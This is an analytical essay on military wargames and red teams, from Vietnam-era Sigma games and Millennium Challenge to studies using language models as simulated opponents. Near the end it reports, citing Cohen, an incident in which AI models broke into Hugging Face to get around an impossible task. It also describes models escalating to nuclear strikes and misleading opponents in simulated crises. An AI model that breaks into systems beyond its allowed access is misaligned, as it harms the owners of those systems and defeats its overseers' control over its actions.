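From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon held a series of political-military games called Sigma, whose players included some of the most senior American officials. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) covers a game played from 6 to 9 April 1964, four months before the Gulf of Tonkin incident led Congress to authorise force. The game had three teams of about 15 players each, and the umpires used their own judgement.

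*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) shows that the Sigma wargames gave accurate warnings about the war. In the games, the Blue team, playing the United States, repeatedly tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, but the North kept fighting. In 1962 the Red team, playing the Communist side, said that it meant to win even if that took years, whereas Blue seemed to want only not to lose. One game ended after five years of fighting with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam, a number that the real deployment passed in 1968.

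The players were worse at anticipating American public opinion. In 1966 the umpires suggested that it might matter more than the Blue team had assumed. Another warning from the games, that Washington would be unable to control escalation, is harder to score because the war spread to Laos and Cambodia but never became an open war with China.

Some of the players took the results seriously. The games made John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, less confident in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks after a wargame had shown them to be ineffective. But General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they put too much emphasis on emotion and too little on calculated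 damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

LeMay's complaint about method was reasonable. When umpires decide freely what bombing achieves, its failure in the game partly reflects their own opinion. Games with different players and scenarios reached the same conclusion, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the umpires held similar views each time. The war later proved the umpires right about bombing, but officials in 1964 could not have known this from the games alone.

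### Ukraine in 2022

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University, an American military college, spent four days wargaming such an invasion. *The Wargame Before the War* (Lacey, Barrick and Barrick, 2022) reports that the game's final positions closely resembled those on the fifth day of the real war. The players on the Russian side tried to bypass Kharkiv, headed for Kyiv and advanced fastest out of Crimea. They also held back much of their firepower in the hope of a quick surrender, as Russia did in the real war, which surprised many analysts.

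The routes were easier to predict because roads, rivers and the known positions of Russian troops limited the options. Predicting the restraint was more impressive because that restraint depended on how Russia's leaders were thinking. But Lacey and the Barricks were judging a game they had run and played themselves, and they judged it after less than a week of war.

They also acknowledge large misses. In the game, Russia concentrated its first strikes on air defences and destroyed nearly all of the Ukrainian air force by the third day. In the war, Russia spread its strikes over more targets, and Ukraine's aircraft kept flying. The game did not simulate the strategic level, such as the foreign support that Ukraine won, and its designers found it hard to account for how President Zelenskyy's leadership affected the will to fight. The university had designed the game to teach officers. Lacey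 and his colleagues write that the war would not have shocked any policymaker if the Pentagon or the White House had played the game, which suggests that neither had.

The Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022) describes how they reopened the game about a month into the war, with each move now standing for three months. They first assumed that Russia would wear Ukraine down and occupy the whole country, but they soon concluded from play that Russia lacked the forces to do so. They then forecast a stalemate in which Ukraine could not retake lost territory. The war did become long and costly, but Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson before the end of 2022.

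RAND's earlier games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states had also assumed a more capable army than the one that invaded Ukraine. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, list poor supply, training and equipment among the differences. But they warn designers not to assume that Russia will repeat its mistakes, because it had expected Ukraine to collapse quickly and might prepare more seriously for its next war.

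### Playing the same crisis 115 times

One way to address the limits of a single run is to play a game many times. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a crisis game designed so that researchers could change important factors and run it again. *International Crisis Stability War Game* (Schneider) covers a much larger series, played between 2017 and 2020 by 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as a national security cabinet in an imaginary crisis. Players in different versions received different information about cyber weaknesses in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and about the means of exploiting them. If teams' choices differ between versions, the information is a likely cause.

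Global 21, the largest game in the Naval War College's history, had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. According to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, computer models helped make the game's combat results more accurate. But it was still a single game, whereas Schneider's 580 players produced 115 results.

Even 115 teams is a modest sample. If half the teams received each of two versions, and about half of all teams chose to escalate, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points between the versions could easily be due to chance. Treating the 580 players as separate results would lower that threshold to about 8 points, but this would be a mistake because teammates decide together.

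Schneider made the comparison cleaner by leaving out the opponent. Her game has one side, two moves and no adjudication, so no Red player responds to a team's moves. With a live opponent, the games would soon diverge, and their second moves would be hard to compare. The experiment can therefore measure how people respond to a preset crisis, but it can't show how two sides would respond to each other.

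Schneider also published her design and data so that others could repeat the work. She says in an interview with the Hoover Institution that this generally doesn't happen in the Defense Department. Her team ran the game in several parts of the world to compare how people from different countries behave. This partly answers Levine's objection about ersatz people, but repetition averages out only the differences between players. If all the players are bolder than they would be with lives at stake, or share a wrong idea of how the enemy thinks, running the game with more teams won't correct the error.

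## Red teams and the problem of playing someone else

When all the players in a wargame share a wrong idea of the enemy, an organisation can assign some people to challenge it. A red team is a group told to think and act as the opponent, or to attack a plan as the opponent would. The term covers three different jobs.

One job of a red team is to play a particular opponent. At the US Army's National Training Center, an opposing force fights visiting units using the tactics it expects an enemy to use.

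Another use of red teams is to argue against a plan. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, gives an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about a draft reply to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy sent his brother Robert and his counsel, Theodore Sorensen, into another room to write a rival draft, and he signed theirs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) is largely about this kind of work. The UK Resilience Academy's notice promoting the handbook describes red teaming as using structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone make a better-informed decision.

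The remaining job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Cyber Scheme (2026), a British body that certifies security testers, defines red teaming as testing an organisation's defences by imitating an attacker who tries to avoid detection. Penetration testing is a more direct search for technical flaws. The Cyber Scheme complains that some clients ask for red teaming because they think it is better, without working out which of the two they need.

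An officer who plays an Iranian admiral does the job badly if he acts in ways no Iranian admiral would. A tester who finds an unlocked window has done her job whether or not she resembles a real burglar, and a critic of a plan only has to be right about the plan. The Defense Science Board groups imitation and attack together as "surrogate adversaries" and also counts advisory boards as red teams. But separating imitation from attack helps explain some of the arguments about what red teams have shown.

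### Setting up a team

A red team needs to be independent of the people whose work it tests, because otherwise it may start to guess what they want to hear. But the Defense Science Board warns that a team that has too little contact with those people becomes "just another sideline critic". Members of the board's task force who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear statement of the team's purpose.

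The board's best example of a lasting team is a US Navy programme from the early 1970s that looked for ways the Soviet Union might find American missile submarines. The team could study the submarines in detail and was free to criticise. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes. It also had an easier task than many red teams, because it worked from physics and engineering and did not have to imitate Soviet thinking.

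Organisers can limit a team's access on purpose. The US Missile Defense Agency had one team made up entirely of British citizens, who studied the American missile shield from foreign sources and unclassified American ones, without contacting its designers. An enemy could presumably learn whatever they learned. In another programme, about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees tried to design ways past American missile defences without classified information, using commercial electronics and standard machine tools. They often built their devices, and several worked in flight tests. After more than a dozen such projects, the board still could not tell whether the work had much effect on the missile defence programme.

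A team's findings therefore need to reach someone who can act on them. In Britain, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives independent advice directly to the defence secretary, according to Modern Civil Service (2023), a government blog. The blog links this work to the 2016 Chilcot report on the Iraq war, which called for more challenge in government decisions. Timing matters too. Officials from the US Joint Forces Command told the Defense Science Board that red teams should start before an organisation has committed large sums and people's careers to an idea. The board added that a team can kill a promising idea by attacking it too early and too hard.

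### Mirror-imaging

A team that imitates a particular opponent also needs to know him well. Otherwise, its members tend towards mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the opponent shares their values and reasoning. A player who asks "What would I do in his place?" may answer according to his own aims instead of the opponent's.

An officer playing a ruler can be inventive about methods and still be wrong about what the ruler wants. Suppose the ruler receives an ultimatum. If he gives in, he will certainly lose power. If he fights, thousands of people will die, but he has a 20 per cent chance of staying in power. If he cares only about staying in power, he will fight. The officer may still think it obvious that the ruler should give in, and may devise clever ways to negotiate his exit.

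Opponents can also surprise planners who understand their aims. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times report, quotes former officials who say that American wargames had repeatedly predicted this. They were speaking after the event, when it is easiest to remember the games whose predictions came true. But Pentagon planners had assumed that Iran would rely on mines, which would have stopped Iran's own tankers too. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said in June 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. Iran instead relied mainly on drones and missiles fired from the shore, and ships carrying its oil kept sailing for weeks, until the United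 States blockaded them in April.

Rubio was thinking about Iran's revenue, so his mistake was not simple mirror-imaging. Iran's record also partly supported his view. It had backed down in 2011 after President Obama sent its leader a secret warning, and it left the strait open after American air strikes in 2025. Dennis Ross, a former White House official, said the lesson of 2011 was that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival for the strait. But the 2026 attack killed Iran's supreme leader at the start, and the attackers called for the government to fall, so Iran's leaders could no longer protect themselves by holding back.

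Even having the enemy's own equipment does not fully solve the problem. In the summer of 1945, the British flew mock raids against a German air defence system they had captured intact in Denmark, to find out how well their jamming had worked. The war in Europe was already over, and the Defense Science Board notes that no German fighters took part and most of the system's operators were inexperienced.

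### The games before Midway

In the Japanese rehearsal for Midway, Admiral Ugaki cut nine bomb hits on his carriers to three, and the episode is now a standard warning about overruling the red team. But accounts differ over what he overruled. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), several carriers were sunk in the game, and the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* goes further, reporting that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, with similar results, and that the umpires ruled his actions "impossible".

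In the Naval War College Museum's less dramatic account, the hits came from bombers based on Midway, and Ugaki's ruling saved only the carrier Akagi. The Kaga stayed sunk for the rest of that game and reappeared in a later one about New Caledonia and Fiji. Bringing her back could have been reasonable, since the later game covered a different operation. Nothing in this account shows that Red foresaw the ambush by American carriers that decided the real battle.

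No records of the games survive. The story of Ugaki's ruling comes from a book that the airman Mitsuo Fuchida wrote with Masatake Okumiya in 1951, for Japanese readers who were critical of their wartime leaders. The Defense Science Board tells much the same story but cites the same book, so its account is not independent confirmation.

If the story is true, Ugaki had good reason to reduce the hits, but the museum reports that he also doubted the Americans would be so aggressive. A red team should have been free to test that belief about the opponent. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully call the rehearsal "four days of scripted silliness". The Defense Science Board reports that the commanders who would carry out the plan hardly knew it and followed the headquarters staff's lead, and that many officers with doubts kept quiet.

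Letting Red play freely might not have revealed the ambush. Nimitz could place his carriers in advance because American codebreakers had read Japanese messages about the operation. A Japanese officer playing Red who believed the codes were secure would have had no good reason to put the American carriers there.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, an American red team did reveal a weakness, and the organisers had to decide what to do about it. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes an exercise that Congress ordered and Joint Forces Command ran over three weeks in the summer of 2002. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. The command wanted to test new ideas for fast, decisive operations that relied on better information about the enemy. A Blue team of 350 people, led by General B. B. Bell, faced a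 Red team of 90 playing a country much like Iraq or Iran in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who distrusted the new ideas, commanded Red.

Van Riper also had reason to distrust the umpires. In a game the year before, they told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where the missiles were. The command promised him a fair contest this time, and its head, General Buck Kernan, said publicly that Red could win.

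Blue began with an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack, so he decided to strike first. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, reports that Red sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lanterns, which gave Blue little to intercept. When Blue's fleet came within range, Red fired missiles at it from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and rammed it with speedboats full of explosives. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes. Zenko and Jones report that 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, while Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026) counts 16.

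According to Van Riper's report, an umpire decided that the attack would not have happened in a real war and returned all but four of the ships to the game. The umpires then forbade Red to shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops or to use chemical weapons. They also told Red to put its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper gave up his command after six days but stayed on as an adviser, and Blue went on to achieve most of its aims.

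The organisers revived the fleet for a practical reason. The exercise had to include a landing, and the paratroopers and marines waiting to practise it were available for only 36 hours. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan said later. Reviving the ships also let Blue apply what it had learned, and it fended off Red's later attacks. If the umpires had let the first result stand and ended the exercise, they would have learned nothing about the other ideas they were supposed to test.

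The restrictions on Red are much harder to defend. The landing's success was no evidence that it would work in a war, because the defenders were not allowed to shoot at it. Pentagon officials nevertheless said that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. Joint Forces Command later admitted in its 752-page report that the organisers had constrained Red until the outcome was "scripted". The Defense Science Board called the exercise more a demonstration than an experiment. Gary Anderson, a member of the Red team, writes with Dilegge in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that teachers of the subject use the exercise as an example of how not to run a wargame.

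Van Riper gave six copies of a critical report to the command's leaders and got no reply. He then emailed his concerns to colleagues, and someone passed the email to the Army Times. The Defense Science Board lists leaks among the reasons leaders lose confidence in red teams, but these leaders had already ignored his report. The Pentagon did not release it until 2024, and then only in part. The exercise still had some effect. Bell said he had learned a great lesson from losing his fleet, and he later had at least 20 red teams set up in his commands.

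Kernan also told Van Riper that he was "playing out of character" and that the real opponent would never have done what he did. This objection is serious if Van Riper's job was to predict a particular government's behaviour, but less so if it was to find out whether a poorer enemy could sink the fleet, because a weakness is worth knowing about even if today's enemy would not think of using it. The organisers had never clearly chosen between those jobs.

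Later wars give mixed evidence about how realistically Van Riper played the enemy. Iraq made no such attack on the American fleet in 2003. Just Security argues that he accurately predicted how Iran would act in 2026, and Iran's local commanders did have authority to fight on without orders, much as his had. But the United States and Israel struck first. *The Price of Doubt* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in the first three months of that war, American ships stopped nearly all the missiles, drones and small boats that Iran sent against them. The strait stayed closed anyway, because shipowners and insurers thought the passage too risky. The ships' success does not settle whether the 2002 attack could have worked, since their defences had 24 more years of development and Iran lacked surprise.

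### Team B

A red team can also make the opponent look more dangerous than he is. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts examine the agency's intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces and write a competing assessment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel of this "Team B". The organisers chose members who already took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA's analysts did.

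Pipes's panel accused the analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders wanted a stable balance because American leaders did. The panel argued that Moscow was seeking superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. The challenge was reasonable, since Soviet military writers did discuss winning such a war. But the panel overstated several Soviet programmes, and it expected far more Backfire bombers than the Soviet Union built.

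Its treatment of submarine detection shows how this could happen. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a working system for finding submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing. An enemy can hide a weapon, as Hamas hid its preparations, but an analyst who treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment needs to say what evidence would change her mind. Otherwise every report, or lack of one, will make the enemy look stronger. An analyst can avoid mirror-imaging without assuming that the opponent is as unlike her as possible.

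The Defense Science Board praises a similar exercise from 1998, in which a commission under Donald Rumsfeld studied the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat from ballistic missiles. The board thought the commission had perhaps influenced the management of missile defence more than any other outside red team. But that influence doesn't show that the commission was accurate, and by 2003 the board was advising Rumsfeld as defence secretary.

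### What a red team's silence is worth

If a red team defeats a plan even once by realistic means, it has shown that the plan can fail against at least one possible opponent. This doesn't hold if the umpires gave Red something like the improbable bomb hits at Midway. If the team finds no way to defeat the plan, the result is harder to interpret.

Suppose a plan has a 50 per cent chance of having a fatal flaw, and a good red team would find such a flaw 70 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the plan has a fatal flaw falls to about 23 per cent. If a second, independent team also finds nothing, it falls to about 8 per cent. But a second team with the same training may miss the same flaws, in which case its failure to find any adds little evidence. If the plan is instead tested only by a timid team that would find a flaw 20 per cent of the time, and that team finds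 nothing, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent.

Nobody knows these percentages. To measure them, an organisation would need a long record of plans that red teams had examined and real opponents had then tested. The Israeli red teams that judged Hamas's leader pragmatic in September 2023 may have made their commanders more confident in a mistaken view.

A red team may find ten ways to sink a navy's ships when the navy can afford to protect against only three. The navy then has to judge which ones its enemy is likely to try, and people who are good at finding weaknesses may know little about that enemy. The enemy may also see which three the navy has protected against and use one of the others.

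## Language models as simulated opponents

Red teams are also expensive, and no group of officers can play the same crisis a thousand times. In the 1980s RAND tried to get round this with a computer program, the Strategy Assessment System, which simulated a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Its "Red Agent" made the Soviet leaders' decisions by following rules about what to do if, say, an offensive stalled or the other side used nuclear weapons. Analysts had to write these rules by hand. Since they did not know how Soviet leaders would think, they wrote several versions of the agent, nicknamed "Ivans", with different attitudes to risk. Anyone could read the rules and argue with them, but an Ivan could use only the reasoning the analysts had thought to include.

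Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't need such rules. They learn from large amounts of text, so they can reply to any move that a player can put into words, including moves the designers never considered. They also make games faster to repeat. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, estimate that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players would need months to complete dozens.

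Neither advantage is evidence that the player resembles a particular government. Suppose a model playing Red attacks in 300 of 1,000 runs. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, but only for how often this model attacks with these instructions. The real government might attack far more often, or never. As League and Dawson point out, more runs won't remove a bias that every run shares. An analyst at RAND could at least look up the rule that made Red attack, but nobody can yet look up a language model's assumptions about Moscow or Beijing, which lie somewhere in billions of numbers.

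### Early results

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The same model controlled all eight. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

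All five models tested escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and they kept building up their armed forces. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. A high score did not always mean violence. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without a single violent act, partly because one act of military posturing cancels out two peaceful steps in the score. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. Its justification for one attack included the lines "We have it! Let's use it" and the argument that many countries had nuclear weapons.

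Rivera and colleagues had no human players in their game, so they could not tell whether people would have been calmer. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made that comparison in a different game. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. On one measure, the newer models did not imitate people better than the older one. The researchers compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 possible actions over two moves. They found no statistically significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, ten with GPT-4 and nine with GPT-4o, the newest of the three.

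The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed, and Lamparth and colleagues call their discussions a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. This is a serious fault in a simulated opponent, which has to represent someone in particular. The experts leaned towards an American point of view, so even a perfect match with them would have been weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

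### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It announced an intended action, which Payne calls a signal, and chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. Payne could therefore check each forecast against the opponent's move, and each signal against the same model's action.

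The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Payne numbered these from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), but the models saw only written descriptions. The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts 200 or more points too low | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
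|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne considers the models generally accurate predictors, but this is hard to judge because the ladder's rungs are unevenly spaced. Artillery exchanges and limited air strikes are at 60 and all-out conventional war with general mobilisation is at 100, so a model that predicted one and got the other would count as accurate to within 50 points. Neighbouring nuclear options can be 150 points apart.

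On average, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be 43 points milder than they were, while Gemini expected them to be 55 points harsher. Claude had almost no overall bias and was also the most effective at misleading others. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the ladder, but at middle levels they went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see its recent signals and actions side by side.

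Deadlines reversed GPT-5.2's results. In games that could run for 40 turns, it usually held back and lost every time. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, with victory for whoever was then ahead, it won three-quarters of the time. The median of its highest escalation rung per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. Forecasts based on its earlier restraint then failed badly. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game.

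Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios. The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, each side was told that its opponent was preparing a first strike and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". A fair test of deadlines would play the same story with and without a time limit.

### Eighteen turns of restraint

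Another game with a deadline shows how a record of past conduct can mislead. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had 20 turns, and both had been warned that defeat would end their government. For 18 turns GPT-5.2 built up what Payne describes as a pattern of restraint. On turn 17 it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18 it made a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's larger nuclear arsenal, and forecast all-out conventional war for turn 19.

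GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, at 725 on the ladder, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets" in the disputed territory. In Payne's simulation, any nuclear-level move has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally going one to three rungs higher than the player intended. This time an accident raised the strikes by three rungs, to an all-out attack on Gemini's capital and cities, which ended the game. Gemini's forecast was 625 points too low even for the move GPT-5.2 had chosen.

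Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but allows that the pattern may have been unintentional. GPT-5.2's stated reasons suggest the simpler explanation that it was reacting to its situation late in the game. It wrote that it was losing, the end was near and it had to match an expanded nuclear attack it expected from Gemini. It even signalled the strikes truthfully, but Gemini would not have seen the signal until the next turn. A player who is cautious until the last moment leaves the same record as one who planned a surprise from the start, and an opponent who extrapolates from that record will be wrong about both.

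### Why do the models escalate?

In 95 per cent of Payne's games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, although two of the higher levels are threats, not attacks. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected something similar when they set up a crisis between two nuclear-armed AI players with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and went no further than nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one player, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still found ways out of the crisis. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

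League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their results still show that Payne's figure doesn't apply to every game, because if 95 per cent of games led to nuclear use, two in a row without it would happen only once in 400 attempts. But there were too few runs to show what made the difference. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no set goal at first and could describe any move they liked instead of picking from a menu.

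One explanation for escalation is the models' training text. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about escalation than de-escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. The GPT-4 version that lacked later training is some evidence for this view, as it had learned mainly from such text and was by far the most likely to use nuclear weapons. But the training text can't explain why a single model held back in one of Payne's scenarios and attacked in another.

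League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives led the models to escalate. Payne's scoring supports them, because the side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory. A player who made a concession would usually have lost territory, which makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight options for making one. People might well have escalated under the same rules, but Payne did not test human players.

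A game with the opposite incentive, a penalty for escalation in the instructions, had the opposite result. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 officers and defence attachés from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the crisis, in which Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged video of the boarding. It kept up the pressure throughout the game but never started open fighting or threatened to use nuclear weapons.

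The list of options may matter too. Of the 30 options on Payne's ladder, 21 are forms of escalation, and a nuclear strike was listed every turn whether or not the model would have thought of it. However, neither the list nor the scoring can fully explain the models' behavior, because it differed between models under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

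League and Dawson propose to settle the matter by playing one scenario with one fixed version of a model, with and without a set goal, and with and without a menu. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 400 runs, half of them with a goal, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 10 percentage points between the two halves. The experiment would show what makes that model escalate, which is worth knowing if governments are going to take advice from such programs, but not whether a foreign government would do the same.

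### Current models and human players

A few studies have tested more recent models on games that people have also played. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four exercises from American university courses, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Groups of students had played governments, companies and other organisations, choosing one economic, one security and one political action in each round. The researchers gave six models the same briefings and options, and counted how often each model's choices matched the students'.

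| Model | Agreement in round 1 | Agreement in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Four of the models clearly beat that rate in the first round, but none did in the second. The second round is the relevant one for simulating an adaptive opponent, because the players were responding to what had happened in the first. Agreement with the students was lowest in the Arctic exercise, a contest between rival powers, and highest in the wildfire exercise, where most players wanted the same thing.

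These figures may make the models look worse than they are. Solopova and colleagues had only one student answer for each choice, and they don't report how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. If two groups would agree only a third of the time, no model could be expected to do better. The students were also taking a business course, and their choices may differ from those the Chinese government would make.

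All six models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and wrote little about outwitting an adversary. But all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so the tone of a model's explanations may be a poor predictor of what it does next.

### The dispute over AI players

The US Air Force intends to use AI on both sides of its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a talk on 30 November 2026 by Eliahu Niewood, who heads the service's studies and analysis. He said the tools for exploring Blue's options "apply equally well on the 'red' side" and suggested building "personas of commanders" to capture the confusion of war, which the Air Force does not know how to include in its games. A year earlier, the service had asked companies for systems in which AI agents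 would represent "every entity" in a game and could play against people or each other.

A retired general, David Deptula, suggested at the same event that this would be especially useful for China, which has not recently fought a major war that Americans could study. That is a good reason to want a simulated Chinese commander, but it also leaves little evidence to check him against. The research on personas isn't encouraging either. Lamparth's simulated pacifists and sociopaths acted alike, though the models that played them are now old. Payne gave one of his leaders a cautious character and the other an unpredictable one, and found that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. He took this as a sign that the characters had not dictated his results, but it also suggests that a model asked to imitate a particular commander may keep its own style.

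The US Marine Corps is trying another kind of AI opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a competition, due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members and defence employees play digital wargames involving drone swarms and aircraft carriers. Their opponent, made by Strategy Robot, uses methods from game theory, closer to those of programs trained to win at poker or chess. The only language model that the announcement mentions helps players review their games afterwards. An opponent built to win, like this one, can be very useful for practice because it may exploit mistakes that a human Red would miss, but a real enemy may have other aims or play badly.

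Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play matrix games as professionals do. In these games, players propose actions and argue about their effects. Cohen argues that such games exist to study how people decide, and that a model lacks the grudges, forgetfulness and fear for survival that shape human decisions. She also doubts that a model would keep the game's secrets or follow its rules. She cites a recent incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for a way around an impossible task.

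Some of these objections are stronger than others. A designer can imitate forgetfulness by limiting what the model sees, and Payne's simulation did let old events fade from the players' records. Human players don't fear for their survival either, and Rubel gives this as one reason they are more aggressive than real commanders. Cohen's point about the purpose of the games is harder to answer. If a staff wants to know how its own officers will handle an ambiguous warning, a model's answer can't replace theirs. Panda and Reddie make the same argument about nuclear crises, and would rather have language models write scenarios, help umpires and search the records of discussions. League and Dawson reply that officials will increasingly decide with AI advice, so a game without AI would leave out part of what it is meant to study. This is a good reason to include AI advisers in a game, but a weaker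 reason to let a model play a foreign leader.

### Plausible opponents

The usual test of a simulated opponent is whether experts find it believable. After the Svalbard game, Wolfe's institute asked the attachés and four specialists on Russia to assess the AI. They recognised its mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and military pressure as typically Russian. But they found it too logical and well organised, with none of the personal threats, sudden gambles and bureaucratic muddle they expected from the Kremlin. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

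Wolfe recommends giving the next version a profile of the leader and rules that make him take bigger risks after a humiliation. This may well make the AI more realistic, but somebody would again have to write down how the opponent thinks, much as with RAND's Ivans. If designers adjust the profile until the specialists are satisfied, the AI will match the specialists' idea of Vladimir Putin, which may be wrong. Wolfe accepts that validating such behaviour "remains inherently difficult".

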